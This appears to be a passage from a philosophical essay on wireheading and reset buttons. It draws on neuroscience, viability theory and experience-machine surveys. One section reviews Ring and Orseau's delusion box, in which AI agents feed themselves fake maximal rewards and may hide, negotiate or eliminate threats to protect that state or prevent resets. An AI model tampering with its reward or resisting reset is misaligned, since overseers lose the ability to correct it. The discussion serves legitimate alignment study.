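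Experiments on people support the distinction between wanting and liking. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that produces surges of dopamine, doesn't raise ordinary people's ratings of their pleasure. When amphetamine or L-DOPA raises dopamine, the size of the surge correlates well with how much people want more of the drug but poorly with how much they like it. Berridge and Kringelbach (2011) add that in addiction, wanting can grow while liking falls.

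Heath's own data partly fit this reading. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an early report on two patients, concludes that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The forum post *The Neuroscience of Pleasure* goes further, saying that a careful reading of the transcripts shows that the electrodes caused wanting, sometimes with an unpleasant nervousness, but caused liking in only a few cases.

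There may therefore be two kinds of wirehead, the blissful and the merely driven, and resets could stop with either kind. A blissful person has no reason to press the reset button, and a driven person who presses another button every seven seconds has little time to press it. The accepted outcome could then be a world full of people who never ask for a reset even though they aren't enjoying themselves at all.

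It would be hard to tell the two apart with a brain scan. Berridge and Kringelbach distinguish brain activity that causes pleasure from activity that only accompanies it. Activity in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, closely tracks how pleasant people say a food is. Yet surgeons cut into the front of the brain in thousands of patients in the 1950s, and as far as anyone can tell, those patients still enjoyed food and sex. Nobody knows whether activity in that part of the cortex causes any pleasure. If the reset condition were based on that activity, the process might settle on a world where something stimulates that spot and nobody feels any better.

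The ventral pallidum, a small brain region, is the best candidate for a cause of pleasure. When Berridge's laboratory damaged it in rats, the rats reacted to sweet tastes with disgust. A man who lost most of it on both sides of his brain after an overdose reported that drinking no longer gave him pleasure, and he stopped craving the drugs he used to take. A wire that produced real bliss would probably have to act on regions like this one.

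### An agent that can edit what it sees

Artificial agents provide a clearer case, because their designers can specify an agent's goal exactly. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine an agent with unlimited computing power that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Its utility depends only on its history of actions and observations.

They then place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program d for the box. The world produces an observation o, and the agent receives d(o). At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can make it show anything.

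Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ in what they want.

- A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and wants as much as possible. It sets the box to show a reward of 1 forever.
- A goal-seeking agent wants to observe that it has reached some goal, the sooner the better. It makes the box show the goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It makes the box show something perfectly predictable.
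- A knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It does not keep using the box.

The agent may be unsure whether a box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Trying the box is worth more than p per step, because the agent gets the full reward of 1 if the box is there. Not trying it is worth less than pr + (1 − p), even on the generous assumption that the agent gets full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when p > pr + (1 − p), which simplifies to

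p > 1/(2 − r)

The less an agent gets from the world, the less evidence it needs that the box exists before it gambles on it. An agent that gets 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure, while one that gets only 0.2 will gamble once it is 56% sure.

The goal-seeking agent needs even less confidence that the box exists, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the goal takes twenty steps to reach in the world and three to display in the box, the agent will use the box even if it thinks the chance that the box exists is just above one in 131,000.

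The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it learns nothing from images it has chosen itself. Suppose sixteen worlds are equally likely, and each real observation rules out half of those that remain. After four real observations the agent knows which world it is in, whereas four images of its own making would leave all sixteen possible.

Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the most suitable kind to build, though they support most of their claims with arguments rather than formal proofs. Their conclusion seems too generous. The agent avoids the box because it wants surprises, and an unforeseen catastrophe would also be a surprise. A resetter of this kind would have no reason to wirehead, but if it remembered earlier runs, it might never stop resetting, because it could learn something from every new history.

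Ring and Orseau then let the world alter the agent's program. In a simple case, the agent either keeps its program or becomes a "simpleton" whose box always shows zero. A perfectly informed reinforcement-learning agent gets a reward of 1 exactly when its program is intact, so it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is survival. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first hide, negotiate or eliminate threats so that it can use its box safely.

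This makes wireheading more dangerous in a world with resets. A reset would end the stimulation, so a powerful wireheaded agent has a reason to stop anyone else from triggering one. B-19 protested when Heath ended his session, but he had no power to prevent it.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* presents one answer, Hibbard's 2012 proposal that the agent calculate utility from its model of the world instead of from its raw observations. An agent that wants Ben to be healthy would then gain nothing by showing itself a picture of a healthy Ben, because its model would still represent him as sick. One objection is that this requires an accurate model. The reply is that an inaccurate model leads to far simpler disasters anyway, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

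### Would anyone want a wire they had never tried?

Ring and Orseau assume that their agent has explored enough to be nearly certain about the box. Reinforcement learning researchers disagree about what happens before an agent has tried such a box.

Suppose a machine gets a reward whenever somebody presses a red button, which is connected to the machine by a cable behind the wall. On one view, the machine learns to want the things that usually come just before the reward, so it ends up wanting people to press the button. It may understand the cable and still not want to short it. It judges that plan by its current values, and it rejects the plan because shorting the cable would ruin the button and make the machine stop caring about it. If it did short the cable once, the huge reward would change its values and it would want to do it again. People seem to be similar, since someone can understand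 how an addictive drug works without wanting to take it.

Critics find this too fragile. They argue that a very stupid machine would enjoy videos of the button, a cleverer one would care about the button itself, and one cleverer still might care about the cable behind it. On this view, people care about the real world because evolution and culture made them do so, and a machine that learned only from its own rewards would lack that protection.

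The two sides are partly talking about different agents. Ring and Orseau's agent is defined as wanting the reward signal, so it would find the delusion box attractive without having tried it. An agent that develops its values from experience may never approach the box. People seem more like the second kind, though some do try dangerous drugs.

Reluctance to wirehead reduces how often people end up wireheaded, but it doesn't make them more likely to press reset once they are. They could still end up wireheaded by accident, out of curiosity, or because somebody else did it to them. How much the reluctance helps depends on how rare these cases are.

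### Ten people with a veto

Suppose ten people each have a reset button. In every run, each person has a 20% chance of ending up wireheaded. Anyone who doesn't has a 10% chance of being satisfied in the ordinary way. All these chances are independent, and people press their button unless they are satisfied or wireheaded.

Each person has a 0.2 chance of being on a wire and a 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 chance of being satisfied without one, so the chance that they don't press is 0.28. The chance that none of the ten press is 0.28¹⁰, or about 1 in 340,000 per run. About 71% of the people who don't press (0.2/0.28) are on wires.

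An accepted world therefore contains about seven wireheads on average, compared with two in an ordinary run. About 11% of ordinary runs have no wireheads. Among accepted worlds, the share is (0.08/0.28)¹⁰, or about four in a million. The ten people would need about 93 billion runs on average to get a world in which all of them were satisfied without wires.

The veto affects some people much more than others. The next table keeps the chance of a wire at 20% and varies how easily a person is satisfied without one.

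| Chance of being satisfied without a wire | Chance of being on a wire in an accepted world |
|---|---|
| 90% | 22% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 1% | 96% |

In the world that lasts, an easily pleased person is hardly more likely to be on a wire than in an ordinary run, while someone whom nothing but a wire could satisfy is certain to be on one. This person might be in constant pain or want to rule everyone else, but might also be unusually kind. If Carl presses whenever anybody anywhere is suffering badly, almost no world will satisfy him without a wire, so he will almost always be on one when the resets stop. The process therefore tends to put people on wires who would otherwise object on behalf of others.

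Wireheading can also end the loop in which Ana and Ben each insist on ruling the world, because the resets can stop as soon as the loser is wireheaded.

Majority rule reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If six of the ten are enough to keep a run, the group needs about 29 runs. On average, the accepted world has between four and five wireheads and nearly four others who are unhappy and can do nothing about it. About one accepted world in 2,200 has no wireheads.

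The result is much worse if wires spread as a single technology. Suppose that in 20% of runs all ten people are on wires, and in the rest nobody is. Everyone must still agree, and the other chances stay the same. An accepted world is then about 2.5 billion times as likely to have everyone on a wire as to have nobody on one. The gap is so large because, without wires, all ten people have to be satisfied by luck in the same run, which is far less likely than one invention reaching everyone.

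Reluctance to try a wire could greatly reduce wireheading in the original example. If it lowered each person's chance of ending up on a wire from 20% to 0.1%, about 91% of accepted worlds would have no wireheads, although the group would need about nine billion runs. Reluctance would help much less with someone who is very hard to please. A person satisfied by only one world in 100,000 would still be on a wire in 99% of accepted worlds.

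### What the resetter remembers

A reset that erases her memory cures a wirehead, because it returns her to the time before she tried a wire. If she keeps her memory, she goes back knowing where to find one, and she may still crave it.

Olds saw a small version of this in rats. He trained hungry rats to run through a maze for electrical stimulation of the brain. Their first run on the first day took more than 100 seconds on average, and their first runs on the next three days took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. Before each of these later runs, they had received no stimulation since the previous day, so they were running for a reward they remembered.

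A shortcut is also easy to remember. An electrode like Olds's stimulated cells up to at least half a millimetre from its tip, so a resetter would need to remember a location only to about the nearest millimetre. A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so about twenty bits are enough to identify one of them. By comparison, Yudkowsky's example figure for human values was 13,333 bits. The resetter would also need a surgeon to implant the electrode, but finding one would be easier than reaching a just and happy civilisation.

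Other people can copy a shortcut too. Suppose the ten people in the example remember earlier runs and talk to each other. There is an 89% chance that at least one of them finds a wire in the first run. If everyone is willing, all ten can use it in the next run, and the resets stop after about two runs instead of 340,000.

Memory could also help people find ordinary satisfaction, but more slowly. Suppose, generously, that anyone who finds a satisfying life can recreate it in every later run, whatever the others do. If nobody used a wire, the last of the ten would find such a life after about 28 runs on average. The wire is quicker because one person's discovery works for everybody, whereas the life that suits Ana may not suit Ben.

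The commenter's private paradise had the same advantage, because its owner could rebuild it without solving anyone else's problems. Suppose the owner takes forty years to reach it the first time and starts to feel guilty after ten years there. On the next attempt, the owner might reach it in twenty years and stay for forty. The share of each run spent in paradise would rise from a fifth to two-thirds.

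The ordinary world may also seem worse by comparison. *Wireheading Done Right* suggests that after a period of intense energy and excitement, people can come to see that state as their real self, so returning to normal life feels like a kind of death. A resetter who felt this way would probably try to get back to wireheading before doing anything else.

### The case for accepting it

Hedonists believe that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. If they are right, the process succeeds when it reaches a world of blissful wireheads, and people who object that the bliss has the wrong cause care about something that doesn't matter in itself. A hedonist who counts the suffering in failed runs has another reason to accept wireheading, because refusing it means going through more of them. In the ten-person example, it takes about 93 billion runs instead of 340,000.

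But a hedonist shouldn't expect resets to lead to the most pleasant world, because mildly comfortable people may press the button as rarely as people in ecstasy. If Berridge is right about wanting, some of those who never press it may feel no pleasure at all, and a hedonist would count their world as a failure too.

*Wireheading Done Right* makes the more practical argument that people dismiss wireheading because the familiar versions are badly designed. Drugs lose their effect, and stopping them causes the opposite feeling, such as anxiety after too many sedatives. Electrodes seem to avoid these problems, but animals and some people using them neglect food, sleep and their families.

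The proposed remedy uses three kinds of pleasure. Fast euphoria is the excitement that comes from exercise or stimulants, and slow euphoria is the calm that comes from a massage or opioids. Spiritual euphoria involves how a person sees life as a whole. In the redesigned brain, feeling one kind makes it temporarily less appealing and makes another easier to reach. An imaginary couple, Link and Leona, work with enormous zest in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon, and relax blissfully at night. They always feel good but never want to stay in the same state for long.

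The author had earlier studied how moods follow one another, using records from hundreds of thousands of people on a social network who described their moods by choosing from 176 words. "Hopeful" and "relieved" often came between depressed moods and good ones, and people who felt "blessed" or "loved" tended to stay in good moods for unusually long. The proposal would in effect change the probabilities in this kind of Markov chain and remove the unpleasant states.

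Nobody has built anything like this, and records of how moods change don't show that engineers could rewire them safely. The author expects the work to take billions of dollars and perhaps centuries. The design is still a useful contrast with the rat at its lever, because Link and Leona would keep an accurate picture of the people around them and could leave any state that threatened to trap them. They would never press the reset button to relieve their own misery, but they could press it to relieve someone else's, if concern for others can still motivate people who never feel bad.

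The author also worries that happy people might lose out to "pure replicators", minds that don't care how they or anyone else feels and put everything into surviving and multiplying. Because these minds put no effort into happiness, they could outcompete anyone who does, and Link and Leona would need useful skills to survive alongside them. The author hopes they could earn a living by discovering new pleasures and selling what they learn, which would work only while some customers cared about pleasure.

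Pure replicators wouldn't ask for a reset either, because they wouldn't mind how much they suffered and a reset would destroy all their copies. Under a universal veto, resets could therefore stop at a world where miserable people don't object as easily as at one where everyone is blissful.

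## Whether a path leads on from there without a reset

A world can keep changing after the resets stop. The 2022 commenter hoped that even a world with a lot of wireheading could develop into something like heaven without anyone asking for a reset on the way. The possible states of the world form a graph, with an arrow from one state to another if the world can change directly from the first to the second. The hope is justified if a path of arrows leads from the state where the process settled to a good one without passing through any state in which somebody would reset.

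On a small map, you can check this by working backwards from the good states. You first mark the good states, then mark every state that has an arrow into a marked one, and repeat the second step until there is nothing new to mark. If the state where the process settled is marked, a path leads from it to a good state without a reset.

### Staying within limits

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed viability theory to study systems that have to stay within limits, such as a fishery that mustn't exhaust its stock. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) defines the theory's two main concepts. The viability kernel of a set of acceptable states contains every state from which the system can stay in the set forever. The capture basin of a target contains every state from which the system can reach the target in finite time,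 and the definition can also require the system to stay within the acceptable set until then.

Suppose the acceptable states are those that nobody resets, and the target is a good world. Then a wireheaded world that can last forever is in the viability kernel. The commenter hoped that it was also in the capture basin, but being in the kernel doesn't imply that.

Aubin and Lesne's *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes* also defines an absorption basin, the set of states from which every possible course reaches the target without breaking the limits. The difference matters because one open path is enough only if somebody can steer the world along it. If the path has ten stages, and at each stage an unsteered world has a 20% chance of entering a state that someone resets, it completes the path about 11% of the time.

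*Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) compares humanity to people in a boat on a river that runs through sunny and dark regions. In some places they must choose between staying in the sun and rowing through the dark to somewhere better. The paper's possible example is colonising other planets, which might be extremely costly. With reset buttons, people can't make this choice, because the boat returns to its starting point as soon as it enters the dark.

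Heitzig and colleagues use "shelter" for a place where the boat stays in the sun without any rowing. They use "sunny" to mean something like a world that meets agreed environmental and living standards. Under a looser meaning, where people only have to feel satisfied, a wireheaded world that runs itself would also be a shelter, and so would count as one of the safest places on the river.

### The route with the highest low point

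Suppose several routes lead to a good world, and people reset whenever satisfaction falls below a fixed limit. To learn whether any route avoids a reset, it helps to find the one whose lowest satisfaction is highest. A route without a reset exists exactly when that lowest level is at or above the limit. For example, if the limit is 3 and satisfaction falls to 2 on one route and 4 on another, only the second avoids a reset. A slightly modified shortest-path algorithm can find the route with the highest low point efficiently.

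But what people will put up with often depends on what they are used to. *Consumption-investment decisions with endogenous reference point and drawdown constraint* (2022) models this for spending, assuming that people find it unbearable to spend far less than they once did and will borrow or sell assets at any cost to avoid it. Under a similar rule for resets, people would press the button when their satisfaction falls more than 2 points below its past peak. The map then needs a separate point for each combination of present state and past peak, because two people in the same world may react differently if their past peaks differ.

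### Four states

Suppose felt satisfaction is 5 in ordinary life, 6 during the transition to a good world, 9 in that world and 10 when wireheaded. People in ordinary life can either begin the transition or start wireheading. People who stop wireheading still have to go through the transition, because nobody has built the good world yet.

| State | Felt satisfaction | Acceptable if the past peak is 5 | Acceptable if the past peak is 10 |
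|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 5 | Yes | No |
| Transition | 6 | Yes | No |
| Good world | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Wireheaded | 10 | Yes | Yes |

Taking the shortcut to the wireheaded world closes a path to the good world that was open from ordinary life. From ordinary life, satisfaction goes from 5 to 6 to 9, so nobody has a reason to reset. From the wireheaded world, it would go from 10 to 6 to 9, and the initial fall of 4 points leads somebody to reset before the good world arrives. They would have tolerated the good world, which is only 1 point below their peak.

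The lowest point on the route from the wireheaded world is 6, compared with 5 on the other route. If the limit were fixed at 5, people could take either route, so the obstacle is the size of the fall. Coming down in small steps doesn't help, because people compare each step with their highest point rather than with the previous step.

The path from ordinary life may also be open only for a while. Kittel and colleagues describe a similar river, where ducklings at one waterfall have only a moment to choose between two streams. If the transition takes fifty years and wires have a 1% chance of catching on first in each year, the chance that the path closes before people reach the end is about 40%. People in the good world could still be tempted by wires, but they could come back as long as somebody kept that world running, because the fall would be only 1 point.

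The result depends on the numbers. The path from the wireheaded world would be open if people tolerated a fall of 4 points, or if the transition felt like 8, but people might still not take it.

### Setting out and turning back

The wireheaded world stays as it is for two separate reasons. Nobody wants to leave it, because they already have 10 and the best they can hope for elsewhere is 9. If people try to leave anyway, the transition feels so much worse that somebody presses the button and they go back.

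Removing either obstacle would still leave the other. If the reset button broke, people could get through the transition but would not want to begin it. If the wires weakened to 8.5, people would want the good world, but they would remember 10 and reset when they reached 6.

Aubin (1993), in *Anti-Pollution Tax Policy*, studies a form of the first obstacle. He wanted to explain why governments raise pollution taxes in sudden jumps and at the last moment, and why some rates seem locked in forever. Under his inertia principle, a system's controls stay the same until it is about to break its limits. If the system enters a region where the existing controls can keep it within those limits indefinitely, it never leaves that region.

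Aubin compares this with fossils from Lake Turkana in Kenya. Animals there stayed much the same for very long periods, then evolved quickly twice, apparently after the water level fell. The inertia principle is an assumption, and Aubin describes his models as metaphors, but the principle fits a wireheaded world well. People there are 2 points above the level at which they would reset, so nothing forces them to change.

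However, their surroundings could still change. *Heavy Viable Trajectories* points out that a system's state may change quite rapidly while its controls stay constant. The wires could stay on while the machines that feed everyone wear out. When the power failed, people would have a strong reason to act, but they would also be back at 5 and would reset.

Random shocks don't solve the problem either. Aubin and Lesne note that random disturbances, as in simulated annealing, can free a process from the first local optimum it reaches. But the wireheaded world already has the most felt satisfaction, so a search guided only by that feeling has no basis for choosing the good world, however thoroughly it explores.

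A failed departure can still be useful. It returns the world to ordinary life and, if nobody remembers earlier runs, erases the past peak, which reopens the path to the good world. Someone who didn't mind more runs might therefore want wireheads to set out even if they were bound to turn back. But reaching the good world this way takes another reset, which the commenter hoped to avoid.

### Expectations that fade

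Aubin notes that a system in crisis can survive by changing its controls or by relaxing its limits. The limits here would relax if people's expectations adjusted to their present satisfaction. Suppose the gap between expectations and satisfaction shrinks by a tenth each year, and people reset only when their satisfaction is more than 2 points below what they now expect.

This doesn't help while people are on full-strength wires, because they expect 10 and get 10, or if they stop suddenly, because they reset before their expectations have had time to fall. They need a dimmer, so that they can go down to 8 at once and then lower the wire by 0.2 a year as their expectations fall. After ten years they are at 6 and can begin the transition without a further drop.

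Somebody still has to want to turn the dimmer, unless the wires slowly lose their effect. As long as satisfaction fell by no more than 0.2 a year, expectations would fall just as fast, and after 25 years people would be back in ordinary life and able to move on without a reset. This would remove both obstacles without anyone trying to. But *Wireheading Done Right* claims that electrodes bypass the mechanism that makes drugs lose their effect. And if the wires lost their effect faster than expectations fell, people would reset.

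Psychologists disagree about how far people adapt. Hedonic adaptation, or the hedonic treadmill, is the idea that people return to a fairly stable level of happiness after good or bad events. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* describes Lykken and Tellegen's strong version of this idea, in which adaptation is quick, complete and inevitable. It also quotes the psychologist Richard Lucas, who concluded from later work that "adaptation is not inevitable".

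Early studies suggested that even winning the lottery or becoming paralysed had fairly small effects on wellbeing. *Predicting wellbeing over one year* notes that these studies used cross-sectional data, which compare different people at one time and so can't show how any one person changed. A later meta-analysis that included studies following people over time found that having children or becoming unemployed can have lasting effects. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* also reports lasting changes after marriage, but evidence of full adaptation to some other large shocks.

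How quickly people recover may depend on the kind of event. According to *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics*, people tend to recover gradually from events they didn't bring about, while job loss or divorce may lower their satisfaction for longer. That is discouraging if giving up a wire is more like a divorce than an accident. But none of this evidence concerns people coming off a wire, so we can infer little from it about how fast their expectations would fall.

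The average speed of adaptation would also be a poor guide when everyone has a reset button. The meta-analysis found that some people adapted to their new circumstances and others didn't, and one person who doesn't adapt is enough to end the run. If each person independently has a 99% chance of adapting in time, everyone in a group of ten adapts in about 90% of runs, but everyone in a group of a thousand adapts in only about one run in 23,000.

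### Bliss that still varies

The philosopher David Pearce proposes using biotechnology to give people wellbeing that is always high but still rises and falls with events. They would never suffer, but they would still feel better when things went well, which would give them reasons to act.

In the example, this is like compressing the scale so that what used to feel like 0 now feels like 8, and 10 still feels like 10. Ordinary life then feels like 9, the transition like 9.2 and the good world like 9.8. A wirehead who changed to this kind of wellbeing and began the transition would drop by only 0.8, so nobody would reset, and the next step would be an improvement.

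The proposal assumes that small differences can motivate people as well as large ones did. Beginning the transition used to raise satisfaction by 1 point and now raises it by 0.2, which may not be enough to motivate anyone to take on years of difficult work. *Wireheading Done Right* describes a design that rotates people through different kinds of pleasure. This would keep them moving between states, but perhaps only in the same cycle every day.

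The change is also unattractive to someone already at 10, since any other state would be worse. It would work better as an alternative people could choose before they tried a wire.

A more serious problem is that squeezing the scale would stop bad feelings from triggering resets. Even a famine that used to feel like 0 would now feel like 8, which is just within the limit. People might work to end the famine, but how it felt would no longer lead anyone to reset. They could then reach the good world without a reset, but also any bad world that left people alive.

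### Promises made in advance

Before she starts, Ana could set a timer that switches her wire off after a year, so that leaving doesn't depend on her wanting to. This works only if she can't disable the timer or get someone else to do it, and the patient who tampered with her own electrode device shows how strong that temptation can be.

The timer only gets Ana started. When it switches the wire off, she drops from 10 to 6 and presses the reset button. To prevent that, she would also have to lock the button in advance, and so would everyone else coming off a wire. If the transition takes twenty years, and each year has a 1% chance of a disaster that people would rightly want to undo, there is about an 18% chance that they will need the button while it is locked.

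A limit on the wire's strength might work better. *Optimal Consumption with Reference to Past Spending Maximum* (2020) models investors who judge their spending against the most they have ever spent. An investor who cares a lot about that peak holds back because they foresee that a spending spree will permanently raise the standard and make all later spending less satisfying.

Limiting wires to 8 would remove both obstacles, because the fall to 6 would be just tolerable and the good world at 9 would be worth leaving for. But the limit has to hold without exception, because even a minute at 10 would raise a person's peak. If each of a hundred people has a 1% chance per year of turning the wire up, there is about a 63% chance that somebody does so in the first year. That person would have to stay on the wire while the others went ahead.

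### Guides who stay off the wire

Part of the world could move first. A minority who have never used wires could go from 5 to 6 to 9 while everyone else stayed at 10. Once the good world was ready, the wireheads could move straight into it and fall by only 1 point. The guides would in effect have added the missing arrow from the wireheaded world to the good one.

This assumes that the guides can keep the wires running and look after the wireheads throughout the transition. The wireheads still prefer 10 to 9, so at the end the guides must also persuade them to come off the wires or disconnect them without their agreement.

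The minority who stay off the wires may be poor guides, because a universal veto tends to leave only easily pleased people in that group, and they may see little need for a better world. If wires spread to everybody at once, there are no guides.

Guides could also start using wires. If each has a 2% chance per year of doing so, only about 13 out of 100 would be left after a century. Their children could replace them, and children who grow up without wires have no peak of 10 to remember. If somebody also raised the wireheads' children without wires, nobody would remember that peak after the last wirehead died. The transition could then go ahead, but too late for the wireheads.

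The guides would also have great power over people who pay little attention to anything outside their own heads. The guides might decide to leave the wireheads where they were and keep the rest of the world for themselves. The wireheads would still feel like 10, so they wouldn't press the button.

### A button that answers to judgement

All these difficulties arise because people reset when they feel bad. Suppose instead that the button worked only when a person judged, after thinking it over, that a reset would be better than going on. A fall to 6 would then not have to end the run, because people could accept it for the sake of what came after, as a patient accepts an operation. They could also decide to set out if they thought a good world at 9 was worth more than a wire at 10.

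This assumes that wireheads can still make such judgements and act on them. The patient with the electrode device had moments of this kind, but they didn't last. If wireheads had one clear day a year, they could decide to leave, but they would also need a way to make the decision last until the next day.

People with sound judgement might also choose a reset over the transition. If they had been able to reset from the beginning, they might never have accepted the wireheaded world. If they can reset only later, they have to compare the transition's chance of success with the likely result of another run. When new runs are a hundred times as likely to produce a wireheaded world as a good one, even a risky transition may be the better choice, especially if the lives in discarded runs count.

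Finally, the people who set out may not live to benefit. If the transition takes a century, most of them give up 10 for 6 and die before anyone reaches 9, so they have to care about people who come later. Each new generation must then decide again whether to go on. If each of four generations has a 90% chance of continuing, the world completes the transition about 66% of the time.

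## Whether not resetting amounts to endorsement

Most ways out of a wireheaded world depend on somebody wanting to leave it. Endorsing that world takes more than not wanting to leave and not pressing the button. Ana, on her wire, could object if she wanted to, but she may be unable to reflect, and she may no longer know what else her life could contain.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, from the same book as his framework of communities, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your brain while you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. In a 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Everyone else can use one too, so nobody needs you to stay behind, and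 once inside you forget that you plugged in. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for the rest of your life.

He expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the feeling of it. If he is right, that counts against hedonism and any other theory on which only a person's states of mind determine how good their life is for them. It doesn't prove those theories false, since most people might prefer something that does them no good. The more careful version of the argument is that people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is worth caring about.

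*The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016) suggests that the experience machine may also be a problem for theories on which a life goes well when people get what they want. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on such a theory, the minority who want to plug in would have better lives inside, and most people deny that they would. A reset button has the same weakness, because it responds to what people want at the time.

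A wire is less drastic than the machine because it changes how Ana feels but not what she sees. Hindriks and Douven tested a similar case in a 2018 survey, in which 29% of people accepted the machine but 53% accepted a pill that gave them the pleasure without changing their perception of the world. Quite a few people might therefore approve of a wire before they had ever felt one.

### Asking people who are already inside

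In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers gave Nozick's scenario to first-year philosophy and marketing students. Most chose reality, but about a third of those who did gave reasons that ignored the terms of the scenario, such as that the machine might break down. Some said they had responsibilities to others. In a 2018 study by Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39% of other people.

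De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the scenario by asking students to imagine that, because of a mix-up, they had spent their whole lives so far in an experience machine. A stranger tells them this and asks whether they want to unplug. Some students were given no details of their real life, while others were told that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, or multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

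In both scenarios, one option means leaving the only life you know. Weijers tried to avoid this by asking students about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in the machine and half outside without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good, and the students were asked which would be best for him. Rowland (2017, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*) repeated this test with people recruited online, but made Boris equally happy either way. Weijers (2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*) again asked people about their own lives, and told a second group that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines.

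| Test | Situation | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | You are in reality | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | You are in the machine and know nothing about life outside | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | You are in the machine, and outside you are in prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | You are in the machine, and outside you are a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Boris is happier in the machine | about 80 | 45% |
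| Rowland | Boris is equally happy in both | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers, 2018 | You are in reality | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | You are in reality, but family and friends are in machines | 101 | 32% |

De Brigard's percentages come from The Chronicle of Higher Education. He attributes them to status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things already are, and concludes that refusing Nozick's machine is no evidence that people value contact with reality. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that people may also be avoiding a risk.

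The bias is easy to overstate. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13% figure and doesn't mention the prison. When De Brigard said nothing about life outside, 13 of 24 students chose to leave, though with so few students the true share could be from about a third to three quarters. When he stressed that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay. Basil Smith asked a similar question of a more varied group in two countries, and 71% chose to stay.

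Smith also suggested a more sympathetic explanation, that anyone who unplugs loses everybody they know. This fits the 2018 survey, in which the share accepting the machine rose from 42% to 68% when staying in reality meant living without family and friends. Some of what looks like attachment to reality, or to the status quo, is probably attachment to particular people.

An earlier version of the Boris test gives a rough measure of how much is left for the bias to explain. In that version, 60% of 124 students recommended the machine when Boris had already spent half his life in it, compared with 48% of 93 when he had only been offered a place. The 12-point difference is on the edge of statistical significance.

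Rowland thinks that most people value both pleasure and reality, and that enough pleasure can outweigh reality. This would explain why few students left the machine for prison and many more left it for Monaco. Critics object that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. He replies that he asked them to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that when both lives are equally happy, choosing reality doesn't require giving up any pleasure, so even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it in case reality matters too.

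### What staying is evidence of

Suppose that everyone either always chooses reality, always chooses the machine, or stays where they start. In Weijers's first test, 84% of students chose reality when they started there, and in De Brigard's first test, 54% chose it when they started in the machine. Taken at face value, these figures mean that 54% of people always choose reality, 16% always choose the machine and 30% stay where they start. About two thirds of the 46% who remain in the machine do so only because they started there. This is only an illustration, because the two tests used different groups of students and worded the scenarios differently.

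Not pressing a reset button is therefore weak evidence that wireheads approve of their world or that anyone has fooled them, because people in a good world would also stay partly out of habit. A considered decision to press is better evidence, since the person has to overcome that habit. A reset also takes away everybody they know, which seems to be the loss that people in these surveys minded most.

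Staying in a world out of habit is another kind of missed reset, so it matters most when good worlds are rare. Suppose a run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a good world. In nearly all other runs, ten people would reject their world if they thought about it, but each has an independent 30% chance of staying out of habit. All ten would then stay in their world in about six runs per million, about six times as often as a good world comes up. People also copy each other's habits, so the real figure would probably be higher.

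People may not know what they would prefer. *Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online experiment in which participants had to learn by trial what various fictitious goods were worth to them. They eventually learned most of their preferences, but not all, and they tried fewer new goods as time went on. People could likewise stop resetting a world because they had stopped looking for anything better.

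### Preferences that fit what is available

People can also come to want only what they can get. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called a want an "adaptive preference" if it changes to fit the available options without the person noticing or choosing the change. Deliberately training yourself to want less, as a Stoic might, is different. One of Elster's tests is whether the change reverses when the options return. If the fox wants the grapes again once he can reach them, he hadn't rejected them because of something he learned about them.

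Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor all their lives often learn to enjoy small mercies and hope for nothing more, so their satisfaction makes their poverty look milder than it is. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water, who showed no anger about their situation until a government programme made them aware of it. Sen and Nussbaum both prefer to judge a life by what the person is able to do and be.

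Adaptation can make a poor world permanent when people would otherwise have reset it. Suppose such a world has a 10% chance of being reset in its first year, and that this chance halves every year as people get used to their lives. The chance that nobody ever resets it is then about 81%. If the chance had stayed at 10% a year, somebody would have reset it eventually.

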